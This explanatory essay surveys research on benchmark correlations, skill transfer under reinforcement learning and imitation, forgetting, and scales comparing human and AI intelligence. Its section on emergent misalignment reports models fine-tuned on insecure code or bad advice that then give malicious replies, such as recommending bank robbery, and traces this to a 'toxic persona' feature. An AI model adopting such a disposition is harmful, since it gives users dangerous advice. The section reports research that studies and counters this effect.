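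Developers also differ in how much they prepare their models for particular tests. They can do this without cheating, by training on similar questions instead of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, suggest that such preparation may explain why one family of models seems better than another. Before testing the models, they fine-tuned them all on the same relevant material. Old and new models then improved with scale in the same way, so part of what looks like progress over time is better preparation.

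If preparation also produced the common factor, giving every model the same preparation should weaken it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

The common factor became stronger after fine-tuning. Two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86% overall, and from 74% to 93% among Alibaba's Qwen models. Unequal preparation therefore seems to produce many of the smaller differences between benchmarks and to obscure the common factor.

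*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result with a reinforcement learning method that adapts each model to the task and needs no training examples. Two mathematics benchmarks had ranked the models quite differently, but their rankings agreed much better after this adaptation.

These results count against one version of the contingent world, in which scores correlate because richer companies prepare their models more thoroughly for every test. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same preparation, and some still did better on nearly everything. But the models ranged 200-fold in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of language and knowledge. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about differences among today's leading models, or about whether training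 them to use a computer would make them better at mathematics.

Other evidence suggests that developers can improve particular abilities separately. Mertens and colleagues compared how efficiently models used compute, after adjusting for developer and release period. On the general exam, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. On hard mathematics problems, the figure was 186 times. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics, which would produce this larger gap if their work mainly improved mathematical ability.

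The data that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected also contain a second factor. When they hid some scores and tried to recover them, two factors worked better than one, including on newer models, so the second factor is more than noise. Programming and long documents are at one end, along with several older Claude models, and competition mathematics and web search are at the other. This factor resembles Claudiness but is not the same, since Epoch found that Claude models were relatively good at computer-use tasks. Several of the benchmarks at the mathematics end also date from 2026, so the factor may partly separate old tests from new ones.

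Developers' spending may be more informative. Epoch AI notes that they are investing heavily in specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if any good training improved everything. But the specialised training might also transfer well to other tasks, in which case developers would want it whether or not any good training improves everything.

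### The choice of benchmarks

Similar tests can inflate a common factor, but they cannot fully explain it, because the factor also appears in very varied collections of tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 133 benchmarks covering areas such as programming, mathematics, images, long documents, factual accuracy and safety. They scored each model on the first component and compared those scores with the benchmark results that developers and others had reported. Models with higher component scores tended to do better on 131 of the 133 benchmarks.

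A subtler problem is that almost every benchmark measures something that developers want their models to do. For example, people publish programming tests because programming is useful, and developers then try to improve their models' scores. In the contingent world, we would expect a strong common factor among such tests, because companies pay for these abilities, and a weaker one among tests of abilities that nobody is trying to improve.

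Epoch AI proposes testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model was trained on. Scores that closely followed the general component would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders do not know what the companies trained their models on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make exceptions to the common factor seem more frequent than they are.

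### One underlying ability

If a single ability underlies the scores, the best candidate so far is skill at predicting text, which is what pretraining teaches. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and answers on question-and-answer websites, all written after the models' release. Of two models that had only been through pretraining, the one that predicted text better also did better on a benchmark after fine-tuning about 89% of the time. The first component that Zhang and colleagues found also rose with pretraining compute.

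This is a real common cause, and it resembles learning ability, since the models that predicted text better also performed better after the same extra training. The link was weaker, at about 75%, for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, probably because that training changes how well a model predicts ordinary text.

But a single score for predicting text can reflect many separate abilities. A model needs some chemistry to predict a chemistry paper and some programming to predict an answer about software. Because the score averages over all these subjects, a model could improve it by learning thousands of separate things, which would then help with thousands of different tasks. Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor in human test scores could arise in much the same way.

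The difference between the two worlds matters most for abilities that these benchmarks leave out, such as persuasion. A company could improve these abilities unintentionally in the deep world, while in the contingent world they would improve only if something in the training exercised them, though that could still happen quickly. Epoch AI expects that even in the contingent world, companies could keep raising every score they care about if they can afford the data and computing power for each.

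## Does training an AI model on one skill improve its others?

Training experiments can show what happens to one ability when another improves, which correlations between benchmarks cannot. Researchers copy a model, train the copy on one skill and compare it with the original. This is a cleaner comparison than any study of people allows.

Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo carried nothing over to other tasks, and neither did later systems, despite huge amounts of practice. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then played against itself. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an online forum post, assumes that a professional player needs 23 years of non-stop play, a deliberate overestimate. It calculates that people still learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did by playing itself, which puts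 AlphaStar's practice on this one game at more than 57,000 years.

Pretraining, by contrast, produces many skills at once. A model that has only learned to predict text can often translate, do arithmetic, write programs and answer questions about law. Each skill may have come from its own part of the training text, so this range of skills is not clear evidence of far transfer.

Narrower pretraining helps to separate these explanations. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models with versions trained further on large collections of programming or mathematical text. The extra training rarely improved the models at anything else, and they lost some of what they had known. A programming version might answer a question about the American president and then start writing computer code. If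 predicting text built one all-purpose ability, training on so much more mathematics should have improved the models more widely.

### Practising mathematics

Developers often use mathematics problems for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics also improves other skills. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

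| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
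| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Detecting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two methods taught mathematics almost equally well. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, whereas imitation improved science and planning but seriously harmed conversation and instruction following.

Mathematics practice raised the planning score by about 55 points, twice the gain on MATH500, which is suspiciously large. The base model had no training in answering questions in a set format, so it probably lost many marks by failing to give a usable answer. Almost any training that taught it to work through a question and finish with a clear answer would have helped. The smaller gains in science and programming are more believable as transfer, though some of them could have the same cause.

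Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in a single index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

Each ΔR is the average gain on a group of tests, as a proportion of the starting score. The index is positive if training on mathematics also helped with the other group. The separate scores are a better guide than the index, which can be very large when the gain in mathematics, its denominator, is small. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, has an index of 741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, even though it got worse at programming and medical questions. Its planning score rose more than sixfold from a very low start, while its mathematics barely improved.

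Among more than 20 publicly available models, most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved at other skills as a result. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on the index than those trained by imitation. These models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with copies of one model is better evidence.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that imitation is inherently narrow. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer after a short period of imitation but got a different result after longer training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough suitable examples. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the early failures may reflect poor training conditions. The damage in the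 table is real, but it comes from a particular way of training by imitation, so the use of imitation alone does not reliably predict it.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as practising mathematics did. If this is right, the training is probably drawing out knowledge from pretraining rather than teaching anything new. Transfer in the other direction was poor. Training that rewarded program-checkable answers soon stopped improving replies to open-ended requests, whatever the prompts were about.

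### Six kinds of problem

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the same sort of experiment in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single field, and tested every copy on all six.

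The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained in another field, but it improved very little at logic, simulation and tables unless it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any practice could bring those skills out, whereas the model had to learn the others. Practice in other fields helped much more with school-level mathematics and simple programs than with competition problems.

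These results may slightly exaggerate transfer. Cheng and colleagues saved each model at intervals during training and reported the version with the best average across all the tests, which favours versions with broad gains.

To distinguish drawing out an old skill from learning a new one, researchers can give the model many attempts at each problem. If it has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

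$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the original model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, training has mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to two models they had trained on a larger mixture of 92,000 problems. The original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version on competition mathematics after 64 attempts. It did not catch up on zebra puzzles, which give clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" and ask who lives where, so the training seems to have added some ability there.

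Training improved performance on these puzzles only for models that had practised such puzzles. The smaller of the two models trained on them scored 39.4. Three other models, which other teams had built from the same original model by reinforcement learning on mathematics or science, scored 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. They had become much better at mathematics but not noticeably better at a puzzle that seems to need the same careful deduction. This failure of transfer is about as clear as any in the human studies.

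Training on a mixture of all 18,000 problems worked about as well in each of the six fields as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. The evidence that variety helps outside those fields is weaker. Cheng and colleagues held out two benchmarks to test unfamiliar tasks, and on both, the smaller model trained on the full mixture did slightly worse than one trained on a narrower set of problems. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture had a clear lead on one benchmark and almost none on the other.

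*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same six fields with smaller models and also found that the benefits depended heavily on which field a model was trained on. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics, the field that developers rely on most, was among the worst sources of transfer. The 14.6-point gain is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that simulation needs its own training. The two studies started with different models, so transfer between two skills may depend on the model as well as on the skills.

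Yang and colleagues also measured which fields should help each other before seeing the results. Training pushes a model's parameters θ in a direction called a gradient. If $g_m$ is the gradient from practising field m and η is the size of the step, the effect on the model's error $L_j$ in another field is approximately

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_m) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta \langle g_m, g_j \rangle$$

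The last term measures how closely the two gradients align. Practising m reduces the error in j if the gradients point in similar directions, has no effect on it if they are at right angles, and increases it if they conflict.

Agreement between gradients is a kind of shared element that researchers can measure before any transfer occurs. Yang and colleagues chose what a model should practise next based on this agreement and on how much the model was currently learning from each field. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that ignored the agreement, so the agreement does seem related to transfer.

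### Playing Snake

Chess lessons and video games have done little to improve people's mathematics. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried similar training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can interpret images, using reinforcement learning to teach it two games. In Snake, it had to steer towards apples without hitting a wall or another snake. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

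Practising both games raised the model's average on three visual mathematics benchmarks from 47.7 to 50.6, and on geometry from 44.8 to 57.1. The largest rise, from 54.9 to 81.7, was on questions about coloured blocks in a picture, such as how many would remain after removing some. Its score on university-level questions in many subjects rose only from 45.7 to 47.7, and its scores on general vision tests hardly changed.

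Xie and colleagues also trained the model on a version of Snake that marked random moves as correct, which works rather like an active control group. The model saw the same boards and instructions but had nothing useful to learn. Its average on the mathematics, block and geometry tests rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 13.2 for real Snake, so the content of the practice mattered.

But the game's instructions included mathematical hints, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without such hints, training on Snake raised the visual mathematics score only from 47.7 to 48.0, though most of the gain on the block questions remained. Several models that other teams had trained on mathematics or reasoning also scored around 80 on those questions, so the original model was probably doing much worse at them than it could have.

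The gains also seem to come from elements the tasks share. Training on Snake helped most with problems about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and training on Rotation helped most with angles and lengths. The model did better at five of seven Atari games it had never practised, but Ms. Pacman accounted for 700 of the roughly 1,000 extra points, and the model's score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0. This is better transfer than most human studies have found, but it is uneven, and some of it is between more similar skills than "from Snake to mathematics" suggests.

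### Failures on similar tasks

Some models fail to transfer a skill even to a slightly different version of the same task. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained three small models on puzzles that require finding a hidden rule relating coloured grids. One model trained on small grids scored 44 points lower on large grids that followed the same rules. When it was trained on large grids and tested on small ones, the gap was only 14 points. Further training kept improving the models on familiar kinds of puzzle but did not steadily improve them on other benchmarks. None scored above 3.5% on ARC-AGI.

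Changing the wording of a task can be enough to prevent transfer. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to follow chains of steps written in symbols. It could do almost none of the same computation when the steps were written as sentences like "Ben hands the token to Max", until it was also trained on sentences.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested whether models trained on one task could do a harder version of it. Training models to build binary search trees, which store numbers so that a program can find them quickly, gave little help with k-d trees, which do the same for points on a map but need extra operations. Training on formal versions of a task helped only modestly with realistic descriptions of it. A computer science student who had mastered binary search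 trees would be expected to learn k-d trees quite easily. However, the models were mostly small, and the experiments measured what they could do immediately rather than how fast they could learn the new version.

### Losing old skills

A neural network can lose old skills while learning a new one, because the same parameters serve both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, someone who practises n-back for a month does not forget how to read.

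In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They made dozens of versions by reinforcement learning and dozens by imitation, then compared versions that had learned the new task equally well. The model's scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed after reinforcement learning but fell after imitation. When the new task was mathematics, imitation lowered those scores sharply even if the model had improved only slightly at the task.

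Their explanation begins with the fact that most tasks have many good solutions. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own answers, so the model tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does. Imitation pulls it towards somebody else's solution, which may be a long way off. They measured the distance as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt from the new task τ, $\pi_0$ is the original model and π is the trained one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers, and is zero if those probabilities are identical. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models.

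In a toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, how much a small network forgot depended more on how far training moved it from its original behaviour than on the training method. The network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd, so "2" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Imitation, which made the network copy arbitrary choices, caused it to forget more of an earlier task, recognising clothes, than reinforcement learning, which let it keep favouring the digits it already preferred. But when the researchers chose the examples for imitation to keep the network as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

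Harmon and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations of model and training and found only low to moderate forgetting in most cases, with less in larger models. They saw little difference in forgetting between the two methods, but they compared models that developers had already released, which differed in data and amount of training. This comparison therefore describes current practice better than it tests the methods themselves.

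The specialised programming models probably retained some of the knowledge they seemed to have forgotten, but had become worse at producing it on request. Harmon and colleagues found that the models gave better answers to general questions when the prompt included a few examples.

Narrow training can also make a model worse at a related skill. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on competition mathematics rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on simple programming tasks was 73.1, compared with 82.3 after training on the ordinary problems.

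### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much wider effect from narrow training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training a model on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance also caused it. One model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not change in this way. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, although the model received only a score and no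 examples to copy.

Training changed how inclined the model was to recommend bank robbery. It did not give the model a new ability, because the model already knew what bank robbery was. The effects of the training were still among the broadest examples of transfer in the literature.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues identified patterns of activity inside the model that became stronger after the training. One of these was also active when the model read speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" pattern to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the training examples, and it also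 brings out the character's other habits.

Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the effect, and 120 examples of correct health advice worked nearly as well. So few examples could plausibly change which character a model plays, but it would be very surprising if they removed a broad new ability.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern could make an ordinary model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They searched a million web pages for text that activated the patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

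Forgetting may also play a part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point out that further training can wear away a model's earlier safety training. When they fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum, the most unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. But forgetting cannot explain everything, because Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the harmlessness of the models' answers ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

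Ability and disposition overlap. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Huan and colleagues' model used words like "But" and "So" more readily, which suggests that it had learned a habit of checking and continuing its reasoning. That habit is a disposition, and it raises scores in science and programming because the model already knows a lot about both. Similarly, Be., a participant in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment, improved on every shape by learning to correct for guessing too low. In AI training so far, habits of this kind, good and bad, seem to spread most widely, while practice at skills such as solving zebra puzzles mostly improves only the skill practiced.

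### How similar is this to training people?

The amount of practice differed greatly between the two studies. Thompson and colleagues' volunteers could have heard about 15,000 letters in 13 hours. Cheng and colleagues' smaller model made about 4.4 million attempts at problems in three days, going through 92,000 problems three times and trying each one 16 times per pass. People might also show more transfer if they could practise on that scale.

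Some longer courses for people have done better than brain training. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, an online literature review, describes a controlled trial of 895 Venezuelan schoolchildren who had lessons in reasoning and decision-making four days a week for a year. Their scores rose by 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations on two tests of general ability, but by only 0.11 on a third. The review suggests looking more closely at studies from this period before relying on them. The lessons were also varied as well as numerous, as in ordinary schooling, so the trial cannot show how much the variety and the amount of teaching each contributed.

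The AI experiments have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues' mixture had six times as many problems as each single field, so the model got more practice along with more variety. Researchers could easily hold the total number of problems constant for a model, unlike for a school. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing a varied series of games by how much each one helps with the others. Its toy simulation assumes that the games draw on shared skills, so we don't yet know whether real games would work this way.

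Learning from mistakes offers another parallel. According to the same review, people who learn software by making errors and thinking about them do better than people whose training steers them away from errors. Their advantage is larger, at 0.8 standard deviations, when they have to adapt what they learned. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own failed attempts, whereas imitation shows it only good answers. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether failures explain why reinforcement learning preserves old skills, and found that it preserves them because the model learns from its own attempts, whether or not the failures count against it.

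Prior learning may be the most important difference between training people and training models. Adult volunteers already know how to take a test, and they already use whatever reasoning ability they have. A model fresh from pretraining may know a great deal and still answer questions badly, because it has only learned to continue text. A short course of training can therefore produce a large gain across many subjects by teaching the model to use what it knows. Such a gain does not measure growth in ability, so it should not be compared directly with the near-zero effects of n-back training.

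Developers can also enlarge a model, which isn't possible with a volunteer's brain, and larger size seems to help. The larger models in Harmon and colleagues' study kept more of their old skills and transferred slightly more of the new ones. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the 32-billion-parameter model, unlike the smaller one, stayed ahead of its original version on competition mathematics however many attempts both had. Apart from the work on GPT-4o and o3-mini, most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Transfer may therefore be stronger in today's leading models, but the experiments don't show how much stronger.

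Fine-tuning on one field resembles brain training, while pretraining is more like schooling. Pretraining and schooling cover many subjects over a long time, and both could produce broad skills through many separate near transfers. The specialised Qwen models support this reading, because training them on much more text without more variety improved their other skills only a little.

The resemblance is limited because pretraining starts from a network with random settings, while a child starts school already able to talk, see and move around. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) asks whether people, too, owe more of their intelligence to language than most scientists assume, given how much neural networks learn from it. It also cites opposing evidence that different brain networks handle language and other kinds of thinking, which suggests to some neuroscientists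 that language has a limited role in thought.

### Arguing from people to machines

Some participants in debates about AI think many of the disagreements come from beliefs about human skill. People who believe that human experts carry a lot from one field to another will expect the same of an AI that becomes superhuman at programming, while those who attribute human skill to years of practice in each field will expect AI to need that practice too.

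The blog Wyclif's Dust makes the second argument openly. It says that people spend years specialising, and being a good lawyer does not make someone a good doctor, so AI will probably master fields slowly, one at a time. It says this could be true even of an AI cleverer than any human, because clever people also need time to learn a new job.

The first belief often rests on examples, such as a chess champion who takes up programming and learns it quickly. One reply is that such people may simply have high general ability. Choosing people for their success at chess selects those who would have learned to program quickly even if chess had taught them nothing useful for programming.

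Comparing copies of the same model before and after training rules this out, so the AI experiments are better evidence about AI than any analogy with experts. They support some of the predictions in Wyclif's Dust, since models needed separate training on skills that pretraining had covered only a little. But they give little support to the claim that adding skills this way is "slow". A lawyer who retrains as a doctor must give up years of work and can learn only one profession at a time. A company can train a model on law and medicine together, as Cheng and colleagues did with six fields in three days, and then run as many copies as it can afford.

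## Can people and AI models be placed on one scale of intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks, so a single number summarises the scores of each person or model fairly well. But that number may not measure the same thing in people as it does in models. To say that AI has reached the human level, we need a scale that puts people and models in a sensible order, and the scale must also have units if we want to say how far one is ahead of the other.

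### Puzzles and science questions

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had trouble ranking people against models when it added human test-takers to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's formula implies that whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark, but people and models do not follow this pattern. On VPCT, a set of visual puzzles, three volunteers got nearly everything right. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, people who had or were studying for PhDs in other subjects scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models do well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles. A single scale that ranks such a model above or below a person with the opposite strengths will predict the wrong order on one of the two tests.

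At first the lab got round this by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. In September 2026 it published a version that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one:

$$\text{score}(t,b) = c_b + \frac{1 - c_b}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_k \lambda_{bk}\theta_{tk} \,-\, d_b\right)}}$$

Here $\theta_{tk}$ is test-taker t's level of ability k, $\lambda_{bk}$ is how much benchmark b depends on that ability, and $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant $c_b$ is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. Because benchmarks depend on the abilities to different degrees, a person can now score higher than an AI model on one benchmark and lower on another.

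The lab named each ability, or axis, after the benchmarks that depend on it most. "Skilled generalists" in the table are well-educated people working outside their own field.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI, VPCT) | Probably above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group |
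| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Below people, but no recent model has taken the main tests |

The models' lead in science is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests favour broad knowledge. Chemists with PhDs scored 43% on one set of chemistry questions and the best model scored 81%, but the questions covered the whole field. The lab thinks these benchmarks measure breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

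The lab had very little data for such a complicated statistical model. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore required experts to be rated at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a committee at least as good as any of its members. It also made the program favor results in which each new AI model in a family was better than the one before. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four of them placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best AI models were below the average person at puzzles and close to passing every human group at long tasks.

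The comparison with people is the weakest part of the results, and the evidence that one axis is too few is much stronger. The lab also tested how well each version predicted scores left out of the fit. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33, and three axes achieved about four-fifths of that improvement. Most of the scores come from AI models, so part of the gain presumably reflects differences among the models.

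### Ten human abilities

Another approach is to start from human psychology and test AI models on each ability that people have. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a successor to Carroll's hierarchy of mental abilities and award up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities:

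| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still lists only these two models. Both are long out of date, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging today's AI.

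The totals also depend on giving each ability the same weight. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to adding the scores at all, because a high score in one ability can then make up for a zero in another. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, but GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero at storing long-term memories.

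The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so it measures how far a model falls short of people but not how far it surpasses them. A model that solved every open problem in mathematics would still get only ten points for mathematics.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that the choice of weights will always be arbitrary, because there are countless possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible one will give it a very different number.

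People usually get around this difficulty by treating human abilities as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to do this because humans are specialised too, as LeCun also says. We see very well, but we do arithmetic slowly and could not survive for long in the deep sea. They describe a mind as more "familiar" or more "strange" depending on how closely its thinking resembles ours. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make.

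*Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, describes a test built to find such mistakes. The researchers wrote questions that most people find easy and kept those that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four attempts. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The finished exam has 544 questions in groups of four, and the questions in each group are close variations on one task.

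The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right on repeated attempts and on every variation of a task, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If errors were random, a model that gets 97% of answers right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But the errors in the exam were not spread evenly, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with those questions than with text.

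Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so the exam shows that strange failures exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use. Such failures can also disappear quickly. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and questions about everyday situations. Its website said that they outperformed every AI model, including Claude Fable, which had scored 81.9%. The makers have since crossed that sentence out.

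Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that sceptics should not conclude from one ridiculous mistake that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as nobody concludes this about people who fall for an optical illusion. They also argue that enthusiasts should not conclude from a high IQ score that a system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

Their argument against a single scale is strongest for comparisons between people and machines. They say that one number loses a lot of information if abilities correlate weakly, but benchmark scores correlate strongly among AI models, so a ranking of models loses less. A 2026 essay on measuring AI progress explains why a single scale fails when we combine people and models. Human brains are similar to one another, and so are language models, so we can draw a line from weak to strong through either group, but the two lines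 point in different directions. The essay gives the example of an imaginary bat scientist, who would rate human vision highly and human sonar very poorly.

### How quickly can they learn?

Defining intelligence as learning ability avoids comparing skills. In simplified form, Chollet measures it as the average, over a range of tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

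Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the learner has practised. Priors are what the learner knew at the start, and experience is the practice it has had since. If two players with the same background become equally good at a new game, one after ten hours and the other after a thousand, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favourable to the definition but questions whether it captures everything people mean by "intelligence".

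Efficiency can also refer to many resources, including time, computing power, data and the risk of losing a game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of video games without instructions, uses the number of actions as a proxy for all of these. People and models play the same games, so their results can be compared directly. An AI system beats the benchmark when it is at least as efficient as people, on average, at games it has never seen.

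By this measure, AI has caught up with people. ARC Prize found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it keep the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with another harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

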